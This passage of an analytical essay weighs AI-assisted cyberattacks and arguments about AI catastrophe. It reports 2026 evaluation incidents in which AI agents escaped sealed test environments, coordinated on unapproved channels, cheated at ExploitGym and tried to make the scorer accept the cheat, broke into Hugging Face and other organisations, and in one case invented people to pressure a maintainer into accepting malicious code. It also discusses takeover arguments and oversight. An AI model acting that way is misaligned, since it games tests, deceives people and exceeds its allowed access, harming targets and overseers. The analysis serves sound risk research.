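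The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged it uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

The claim by Hendrycks and his co-authors is about systems that are hard to repair. Lohn could easily accept it for those systems and still expect the opposite for a phone that updates itself overnight. They therefore disagree mostly about how much of what society depends on is slow to repair.

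### Finding flaws and fixing them

The clearest measurement of AI-assisted repair comes from a competition that DARPA, the American defence research agency, finished in August 2025. Automated systems searched real software in which the organisers had planted flaws. They found 54 and repaired 43 of them, or 80 per cent. In the extension of the zero-day model discussed earlier, a repair rate of 80 per cent was enough for defenders to keep some of their late advantage. But the competition didn't test whether thousands of separate organisations would install the repairs.

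Developers have tried to give defenders a head start by letting them use powerful models first. Anthropic did this with Mythos through Project Glasswing, whose partners included the bank JPMorgan Chase, and OpenAI has a programme called Daybreak. The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) quotes a claim that Mythos "found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" early on. Without the number repaired, this count is weak evidence of improved safety. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI has used models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems.

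If only vetted defenders had the best models, the lag of open models behind closed ones suggests they would have a head start of perhaps four to seven months before anyone could download an equivalent. That is plenty of time to repair a web browser but very little to repair a power station. The head start may be even shorter, because the NCSC has found attackers using illegal resellers to reach closed models.

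Attackers were getting faster before AI agents could do much. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixed fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023, among flaws that attackers exploited. Defenders are much slower. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations fully repaired only about 54 per cent of the known flaws it examined in devices at the edge of company networks, such as remote-access systems, during the year. The median repair time was 32 days.

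A published patch shows what changed in a program, and therefore where the flaw was. With AI agents, attackers can now turn a new patch into a working attack within hours. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers have used language models to do this.

To see who would lose most from this, suppose one organisation halves its share of unpatched machines every 32 days and a more careful one halves it every two days. The table gives the share still unpatched when the attack arrives.

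| Attack arrives | Slow organisation | Careful organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days after the patch | 90% | 18% |
| 6 hours after the patch | Over 99% | 92% |

Faster attacks hardly affect the slow organisation, which was already almost completely exposed, but they remove most of the protection that the careful one gained by patching within days. This helps to explain why Haigh now tells British organisations to patch within hours. An organisation that halved its unpatched share every three hours would still be 25 per cent unpatched after six hours.

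Patching that fast probably means installing updates automatically, without much testing, which has its own dangers. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update to CrowdStrike's security software accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Evidence about real attacks is recent and consists mostly of individual cases. On 16 November 2026 Google described what it called the first attack it had observed in which AI found and exploited flaws without human intervention. Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that Google had found the attacker's server exposed online. The system on the server compared software before and after each patch, wrote attacks and launched them. A person had still set it up and apparently chosen to target French websites, so "without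 human intervention" describes only how the attack ran.

Other attackers have adapted tools that security professionals built to test their clients' defences. In mid-November the FBI warned that criminals and other hostile groups had used one of them, ARTEX, since at least August. The bureau said the tool lets people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once. This is Bostrom's Type-1 pattern, in which a capability spreads to more people, but the harm is far below anything he had in mind.

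The NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It said that the speed, persistence and cost of attacks had changed, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new and the tools gave attackers no capability they couldn't already get.

The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of the first five attacks in Switzerland that used AI agents succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. In Britain, an AI-assisted attack on the ministry that pays pensions and benefits left millions of claimants unable to use many of its online services for at least five days, TRT Haber reports.

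The AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for credentials to its cloud systems, but related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* describes a campaign against East Asian universities in which some long attempts failed and another exploited a previously unknown flaw. It also describes an agent that took five minutes to go from searching public code for exposed credentials to extracting secrets from a cloud service.

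One can't work out a success rate from such cases, because nobody examines most failed attempts closely enough to tell whether an AI agent made them. Four successes out of five in Switzerland may only mean that investigators look harder at attacks that succeed. Eurasia Review makes a similar point about South Korea, where 37 financial companies reported 40 hacking incidents in about five weeks. That figure covers all reported hacking, whether or not AI played a part.

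Counts of serious incidents don't yet show a surge. The NCSC dealt with 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, after reporting 204 the year before. The agency may have changed how it counts, and the year ended just before the rise it noticed in September. Still, the drop suggests that AI had not overwhelmed defenders by the summer.

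So far the data support the mechanism Hendrycks and his co-authors describe better than their conclusion. Attackers are getting in through old, unpatched vulnerabilities, and some have reached critical infrastructure. But nobody has shown that total damage has risen much, and there are no comparable figures for attacks that AI helped to prevent. The *International AI Safety Report*'s uncertainty about the overall balance still seems right, but for organisations that can't patch quickly, the balance has probably shifted towards attack.

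### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although no one behind them wanted the attack. In each of the attacks described above, someone did, or seems to have.

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well they can exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. Instead, the agents communicated through channels they had no permission to use, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and got into other companies' systems. According to OpenAI, the safeguards had been reduced, and most of the activity came from an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

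Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and on 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent had been responsible, though it didn't know whose. Five days later, OpenAI said the agent was its own. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as strongly believing that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". By then his company had reported the break-in to the police.

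There had been earlier warning signs. According to the contents list of OpenAI's technical report, agents used a shared software store to communicate in May and compromised it in early July, causing an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them.

OpenAI also let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody at OpenAI had approved. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

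Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, explains that within four hours the agents had a way of cheating at every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheat. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the apparent purpose of the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how that program worked. Early reports, such as Fortune (2026) in July, said instead that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's data for answers that would let them pass the test.

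"Motive" here means the goal that best explains what the agents wrote and did. It is inferred, and some of the evidence is unreliable, because noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts examined were spoofed. OpenAI also decided what to redact, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the exceptions they noted.

In July, OpenAI said the agents had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". In August, it said their actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Both descriptions can be true if the agents were pursuing a high score, even by cheating, while OpenAI wanted to know how well they could hack.

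### Anthropic's breaches and AISI's 122 runs

Other organisations then checked their own records and found similar cases. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that malicious software published by one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

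AISI found its own case on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cyber range. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the worst, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it. A human maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no evidence of real harm.

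The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and turned off the filters that developers use to block dangerous behaviour, to find out what the models could do at their most capable. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope.

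AISI's breakdown by model allows a rough comparison.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| The five others | 44 | 0 |

Finding no cases in 44 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent (by the rule of 3/*n*), so the five other models may not be as safe as they look. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. A single agent's behaviour may therefore account for several of the nine Mythos runs.

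The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets, given the open internet and the missing filters. Those choices by AISI did make the attacks possible, but they don't fully explain them, because some agents attacked real targets even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Until 2026, leaving the internet open had looked like an acceptable risk. AISI says it had accepted that trade-off for earlier, weaker models and didn't reconsider it quickly enough.

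It is also unclear whether the agents understood that their targets were real, and AISI's analysis found mixed evidence. If an agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, its behaviour is better described as a factual mistake than as a willingness to harm people, though the maintainer would have been just as badly off.

### The Astra simulation

To study unsanctioned attacks safely, AISI built a simulation with fake outside targets. On 28 September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*). AISI used a pre-release version of Astra and had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters.

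OpenAI, by contrast, says its evaluations show that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra's actions received 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for Sol. The flagged actions included using a credential to read private messages and getting round a safeguard on live software.

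Both results could be correct. AISI's figure counts completed attacks, so it combines how often a model tries with how often it succeeds. If both models tried in 30 per cent of runs but Sol succeeded in only a fifth of its attempts, the results would be close to those AISI found. Astra would then be more dangerous without attempting attacks any more often. The settings also differed, and a model might stay within limits in routine work but break them when it gets stuck on a difficult hacking task. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of failures in tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

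A low rate can still mean many incidents, because companies use agents on a very large scale. Thirty-four flags in 54,218 tasks is about one in 1,600. At that rate, a company whose agents did a million tasks a day would have about 630 serious flags daily. Most of these incidents would presumably do little damage, but the company would need a way to find the few that mattered.

### Accident or attack

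All of these cases were accidents by the usual test of intent, because nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI wanted to harm the people and companies their agents attacked. Willison files the Hugging Face case under "accidental cyberattacks". The label is accurate, although safety engineers normally handle accidents and attacks separately.

The agents in these incidents searched for weaknesses in the safeguards, and when one route failed they tried another. The hazard in an ordinary accident, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory, doesn't do this. Safeguards that would each stop a random fault may all fail against something that keeps looking for a gap, so multiplying their failure rates, as Fouchier did for his laboratory, would be even less justified here. The agents also didn't act independently of one another. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of joining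 the attack on Hugging Face, about 12 would have joined. About 700 did, probably because they were similar and could read one another's messages.

The incidents also weaken the earlier conclusion that some Type-1 technologies would be much safer if nobody had bad intentions. An agent doing legitimate work can produce an attack as a by-product, so some harm that once required a malicious person can now happen by accident, and catching more criminals would not reduce it.

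Responsibility is harder to assign. On the legal scale from intent to true accident, a company that misses several warnings is closer to negligence. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, none of these cases was purely structural, because a more careful person could probably have prevented each one by blocking internet access or acting on an earlier sign. Yet three organisations with strong security teams made similar mistakes within a few months, and AISI says the settings it used had been common practice. All three were testing models that improved faster than their test environments did. This pattern suggests a structural cause behind what look like separate accidents.

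METR wants independent investigators to look for the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it says they should establish whether a particular part of a model's training rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would address that. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. Plane crash investigators work in a similar way, and the incidents so far have done little enough harm that people can learn from them as they do from crashes.

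### How far this is from devastation

None of these unprompted attacks did damage anywhere near Bostrom's threshold. AISI found no real harm, Hugging Face contained its intruders, and Anthropic's malicious software reached 15 systems. The deliberate attack on the British benefits ministry affected far more people.

Even the worst cyber attacks on record did far less harm than an event that cuts world GDP by more than half for over a decade or kills 15 per cent of humanity. The White House estimated the damage from NotPetya, a destructive Russian program that spread around the world in 2017, at about $10 billion. Such a fall in GDP would cost more than $500 trillion, over 50,000 times as much. Cyber attacks are even further from causing that many deaths, since people can usually restore a computer system within days or weeks. To kill 15 per cent of humanity, an attack would probably have to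 stop the supply of food, water or power in many countries at once and prevent anyone from restoring it for months.

A cyber incident could also do great harm indirectly, by frightening a government. For five days, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. If a similar agent got into a military network during a crisis, the officers who found it might reasonably suspect the enemy, and the enemy could not prove that it hadn't sent the agent. Where striking first brings a large advantage, even a modest suspicion could lead to war. This has not happened, and separate sources of information would help officers to check, as they did at NORAD. But the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from faults that showed no sign of hostile intent once traced, whereas an agent's intrusion would still look like an attack on close inspection.

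The incidents of 2026 also ended well partly because of luck. AISI writes that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

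## Arguments and expert forecasts about advanced AI

In the 2026 incidents, people could still stop the AI agents once they noticed them. Researchers disagree about whether people will be able to stop much more capable systems, and about whether people could lose control through ordinary competition, without any AI system attacking anyone. Whether advanced AI is catastrophic by default depends largely on how well existing institutions can adapt, which researchers also dispute.

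### The argument that superintelligence would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most pessimistic case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Superintelligence means AI that is better than people at almost every mental task. They argue that if anyone builds it with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die, whatever the builder intended. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

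- Developers don't write an AI system's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can reliably read its goals from those numbers.
- Training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to pursue goals persistently.
- Those goals will differ from the ones the developers had in mind. Evolution, for example, selected people for leaving descendants, yet people invented contraception.
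- Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, and with nobody able to interfere. A superintelligence would therefore have reason to take what people need to live, even if it had nothing against them.
- It would win any conflict.
- People get only one attempt, because nobody would survive a failure to correct the mistake.

The claim that people get only one attempt seems the most open to doubt. Developers build a long series of systems, each somewhat stronger than the last, and they can test and retrain every one, which evolution never did with people's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can only run these tests on systems too weak to take over, and that a system may behave differently once it can win. Their reply is strongest if capabilities jump suddenly. If capabilities rise in small steps, the last system people can control will be much like the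 first one they can't, so experience with the earlier system should be useful.

The attack on Hugging Face is evidence for both sides. OpenAI's agents pursued a high score in a way their developers didn't want, as the argument predicts. But they were caught, and developers can study what went wrong.

Bostrom classifies superintelligence as Type-2a, which applies if developers know the danger but go ahead for fear of losing a race. A disaster would instead be Type-0 if they believed superintelligence was safe and would have built it even without rivals. Recent statements from the industry fit Type-2a better. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance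 of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

If the necessary computing power became cheap, the danger would also resemble Type-1, because thousands of groups might be able to build a superintelligence. But none of them would need to want destruction to cause it, so reducing the "apocalyptic residual", the actors who do want it, would hardly help.

### The argument that people lose influence gradually

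In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe an existential catastrophe that needs neither a hostile AI system nor a sudden breakthrough. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could fill these roles better and more cheaply, firms and governments would have less reason to look after people.

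Some oil-dependent countries already show part of this pattern. A government that gets most of its revenue from oil has less need for an educated, productive population than one that relies on taxing wages. Automated weapons might also let a government fire on a crowd when soldiers would refuse.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human influence in one area lead to losses in others. Companies that earn most of their money through AI could use that money to influence laws, and AI systems that produce most news and entertainment could influence what voters want. David Krueger, a co-author, told the Los Angeles Times that as AI automates more of society, "we are handing over more and more power to it".

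The weakest step in the argument is from losing economic importance to permanently losing control. People would still own the companies and be able to vote, and they could use AI to understand what was happening and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that whoever holds back loses out to competitors, so each firm or country might keep automating even if most people disliked the result. This is plausible for a single firm, but governments have often restrained profitable industries when enough voters objected, as they did with CFCs.

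*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This is open to doubt because AI progress depends on working institutions. Chip factories need investors, stable supply chains and customers, so a society that was breaking down might no longer be able to improve its AI.

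Gradual disempowerment is mainly a Type-2b vulnerability. Each firm gains by replacing a few more workers, and no single replacement does noticeable harm. Rivalry between states adds an element of Type-2a, since a country that kept people in charge of its army might fear an enemy that could act faster. But gradual disempowerment may not meet Bostrom's numerical threshold. World GDP could grow quickly while people lost control of the economy, and nobody would have to die. Whether this is "at least as bad as" the death of 15 per cent of humanity depends on how much one values self-government.

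Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a related path that would more clearly reach the threshold. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an AI takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken economic and political structures until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. The accumulative path is close to Manheim's fragile world, with AI as the main source of fragility.

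Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort scenarios in which AI kills all or almost all humans by who intended the killing: states, other institutions, individuals, AI itself, or nobody. They point out that humanity has to avoid all five kinds to survive. A treaty against autonomous weapons, for example, might stop a state from using them for mass killing without preventing a collapse that nobody intended.

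### The reply that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with both arguments in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI may change society as much as electricity did, but over decades, because after a method is invented, people have to build products with it and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, such as in medicine.

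Slow adoption would give people time to find problems and fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control a powerful system without first giving it perfect goals, by limiting its access, monitoring it and auditing what it does. They favour strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call resilience, over trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading. They also cite self-driving cars, where firms with poor safety records, such as Uber and Cruise, dropped out while the more careful Waymo expanded.

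That example works because a car crash is visible, traceable to one company and small enough for the industry to survive. The market would not correct a first accident that killed everyone. It might also fail to correct a gradual loss of human influence, because people might not notice it.

The most doubtful step in the argument is the inference that slow diffusion makes AI safe. Slow diffusion limits the harm that customers can do or suffer, but developers use their own systems long before customers get them. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from a model that OpenAI had never released. If a system could do catastrophic harm from inside the company that built it, slow adoption elsewhere would offer little protection. Resilience may also improve unevenly, because operators of critical infrastructure are slow to patch it.

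Narayanan and Kapoor in effect deny that advanced AI is a black ball of any type. They accept that it could cause serious Type-2b harm, such as greater inequality, but expect ordinary politics to be able to deal with it. Their disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore partly about technology and partly about whether anyone would be able to respond after the first serious failure.

### Starting from doom

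Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the usual question round. They begin with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then ask what could make one of the premises false, and find four main possibilities:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
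- Alignment: powerful AI systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some do have such a reason, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, observes that debates about AI usually take humanity's survival for granted and ask what might go wrong. If the debate instead starts by assuming that humanity will not survive, optimists have to say which safeguard they are relying on. But the choice of starting point is not evidence, because someone with consistent beliefs would reach the same probability from either one.

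Cappelen and colleagues find problems with all four stories. A technical plateau would have to stop AI short of human ability, because millions of AI systems no cleverer than people might be dangerous enough. A ban would have to last for the thousands of years they consider, even though every country and company would be tempted to break it. Alignment requires only that AI systems leave people alone, but if one did so by flying off into space, developers would build another that was more useful to them. Oversight would have to be almost perfect, because a yearly failure rate of 0.1 per cent would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in a thousand years.

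They think an accident could be the most likely route to a ban, if it was large, clearly caused by AI and hard to prevent with small changes. They therefore suggest that preventing moderate accidents could do harm in the long run, by removing warnings that might persuade governments to act. By their criteria, the Hugging Face attack was a poor warning because it did little damage and people could blame it on OpenAI's reduced safeguards.

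Rory Svarc has defended the alignment story against them. In their response to critics, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could deter AI systems far more powerful than themselves. They also repeat that their estimates cover thousands of years, so the estimates aren't directly comparable with forecasts for the next decade.

### What correlated failures do to the estimate

If four safeguards are independent and each fails half the time, the chance that all four fail is

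0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

or about 6 per cent. The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If each safeguard works only 10 per cent of the time, all four fail 66 per cent of the time, and if each works 90 per cent of the time, all four fail once in 10,000.

It is also sensitive to shared causes. For example, an intense race between countries could lead them to fund the research that overcomes scientific barriers, prevent agreement on a ban, and leave too little time for work on alignment and oversight. Suppose a shared cause defeats all four safeguards with probability *c*, and that they otherwise fail independently. If each safeguard's overall failure rate stays at 50 per cent, its failure rate without the shared cause is *f* = (0.5 − *c*)/(1 − *c*). The chance that all four fail is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*f*⁴.

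| Chance of a shared cause that defeats all four | Chance that each safeguard fails | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 6% |
| 10% | 50% | 14% |
| 25% | 50% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Each safeguard is equally reliable in the top and bottom rows, but disaster is eight times as likely in the bottom row because four safeguards there protect no better than one.

Cappelen and colleagues avoid assuming independence by asking how likely each story is if the earlier ones have already failed. Their 6 per cent figure is for someone who gives each story a 50 per cent chance even after the earlier ones have failed. This may be too generous, because a world where a ban has failed is probably one where developers are racing, which should make alignment and oversight less likely. If the first story fails half the time and each later one fails 80 per cent of the time after that, the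 chance of doom is 26 per cent. But one story's failure can also make the next story less likely to fail. For example, rapid progress towards dangerous AI might frighten governments into a ban they would not otherwise have considered.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5 per cent unless one is very confident in some of the stories. That figure is the chance of doom after people have tried everything, including a worldwide ban. An estimate of what happens by default should leave out the ban, because it would be an exceptional countermeasure. If each of the other three safeguards fails half the time when the ones before it have failed, the risk is 12.5 per cent. This is more than twice as high, but still well short of making catastrophe likely, let alone "extremely likely". On these numbers, AI would be very dangerous but not catastrophic by default.

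### Forecasts of AI and epidemics

Forecasters can answer narrower questions with less guesswork. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 biosecurity and biology experts and 22 leading general forecasters. The participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if language models reached certain levels of ability.

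| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the bottom row were a requirement to keep the most advanced models closed, measures to stop users from bypassing the models' restrictions, and a legal requirement for synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these would remove almost nine-tenths of the added risk. This is hopeful, but it depends on governments in the major economies enforcing the rules on closed models and DNA orders.

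Bostrom's threshold is more than 10,000 times as many deaths as even the worst case in the table. The study also gives a single figure for all human-caused epidemics, although its main subject was bioweapons. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, "human-caused" explicitly includes laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases. Someone who expected only attacks could therefore give the same answer as someone who expected only accidents.

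The two surveys are hard to reconcile. OpenAI's o3 had matched the top virologists on the test by April 2025, so the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5 per cent had apparently been met. Yet Parry and colleagues' forecasters, surveyed later that year, gave a median of 0.3 per cent, even though their question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. This may be because they were a different group of people, or because experts find a test score more alarming as a hypothetical than once a model has achieved it and nothing terrible has followed.

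### Surveys about AI catastrophe

In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, subject experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at about 0.4 per cent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely converged. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the forecasters hadn't seen most of the AI progress that people argue about today.

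The research group AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys of AI researchers. Its best-known question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asks for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues' report of that survey, found that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

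AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, gives a median risk estimate of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent. About a quarter of respondents put the risk at 25 per cent or more. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues, and about 10 per cent replied. AI Impacts thinks the sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

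The question has no time limit and does not specify a cause. It combines extinction with disempowerment, so Yudkowsky and Kulveit could both give a high number while describing different futures. It also does not separate the risk by default from the chance that people will act to prevent it. A researcher who sees a 50 per cent chance of disaster under present institutions, and an 80 per cent chance that drastic action will prevent it, should answer 10 per cent. A researcher who expects no drastic action and thinks the risk under present institutions is only 10 per cent should give the same answer.

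Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change experts' forecasts. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects, along with how experts are selected, among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

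Who is asked can affect the answers even more than how the question is worded. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the mean answer to a similar question was 50.5 per cent before the discussion began. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded", which brought the question closer to the default outcome, but they think the unusual audience probably explains part of the difference. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the largest AI laboratories. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Geoffrey Irving, puts the chance of extinction at about half, and that Palisade says the sample is not representative.

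Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050, and their answers varied widely. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent, some respondents thought the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak, and others thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

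### Separating accident, misuse and structure

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to asking about default outcomes separately for each cause. Between September and November 2025 they surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, showing them one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of risk would cause a catastrophe within five years, both if governments and companies took no additional measures against AI risks and if they took "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones.

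| Kind of risk | Main cause | No additional measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Misuse, misalignment or accident | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Deliberate use | 21% | 12% |
| Misaligned AI systems | AI pursuing unintended goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | Structural | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if no additional measures were taken. But they could count a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe harm to democracy or human rights as a catastrophe. The $100 billion figure is thousands of times smaller than the economic loss in Bostrom's threshold. These answers therefore don't suggest a 20 per cent chance of civilisational devastation by 2030.

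The categories also overlap. If a company in a race released a misaligned system that then attacked a power grid, the disaster could belong in all four rows, so the figures can't be added together. Still, the experts rated the risks that need no malicious person nearly as serious as deliberate attack. They also expected modest measures to cut the risk from competition by more than half, which suggests they think racing is easier to stop than the pessimists do.

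Other recent surveys cover causes in less detail. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers in October 2026. Most thought the main dangers were how people use AI and its effects as it spreads through society, and about 30 per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of national security professionals judged the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at least as high as they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI, a result that depends on their tolerance for risk as well as their estimate of it.

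*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a survey that put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and asked each to choose the most likely of four causes. The answers are weak evidence about the actual risk, since the models learned from human-written text, probably including earlier surveys.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

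Nobody can check a forecast of extinction against past extinctions, so evidence about forecasters' calibration has to come from questions that are easier to check. Experts and superforecasters in the 2025 epidemic study mostly expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but o3 did so within months. Participants in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute later reported that superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts an 8.6 per cent chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did reach that standard by then.

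In the laboratory trial, however, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices. Even the superforecasters, who came closest, expected 16 per cent of the novices with language models to succeed, about three times the actual share. Forecasts of catastrophe depend both on how much AI helps beginners and on how well it does in tests, which forecasters have underestimated, so these forecasts could be too high or too low.

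After learning the trial's result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters lowered their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best went from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent. Their success in the trial is weak evidence for the lower figures, because the group was small and skill at predicting an eight-week trial may not carry over to predicting epidemics.

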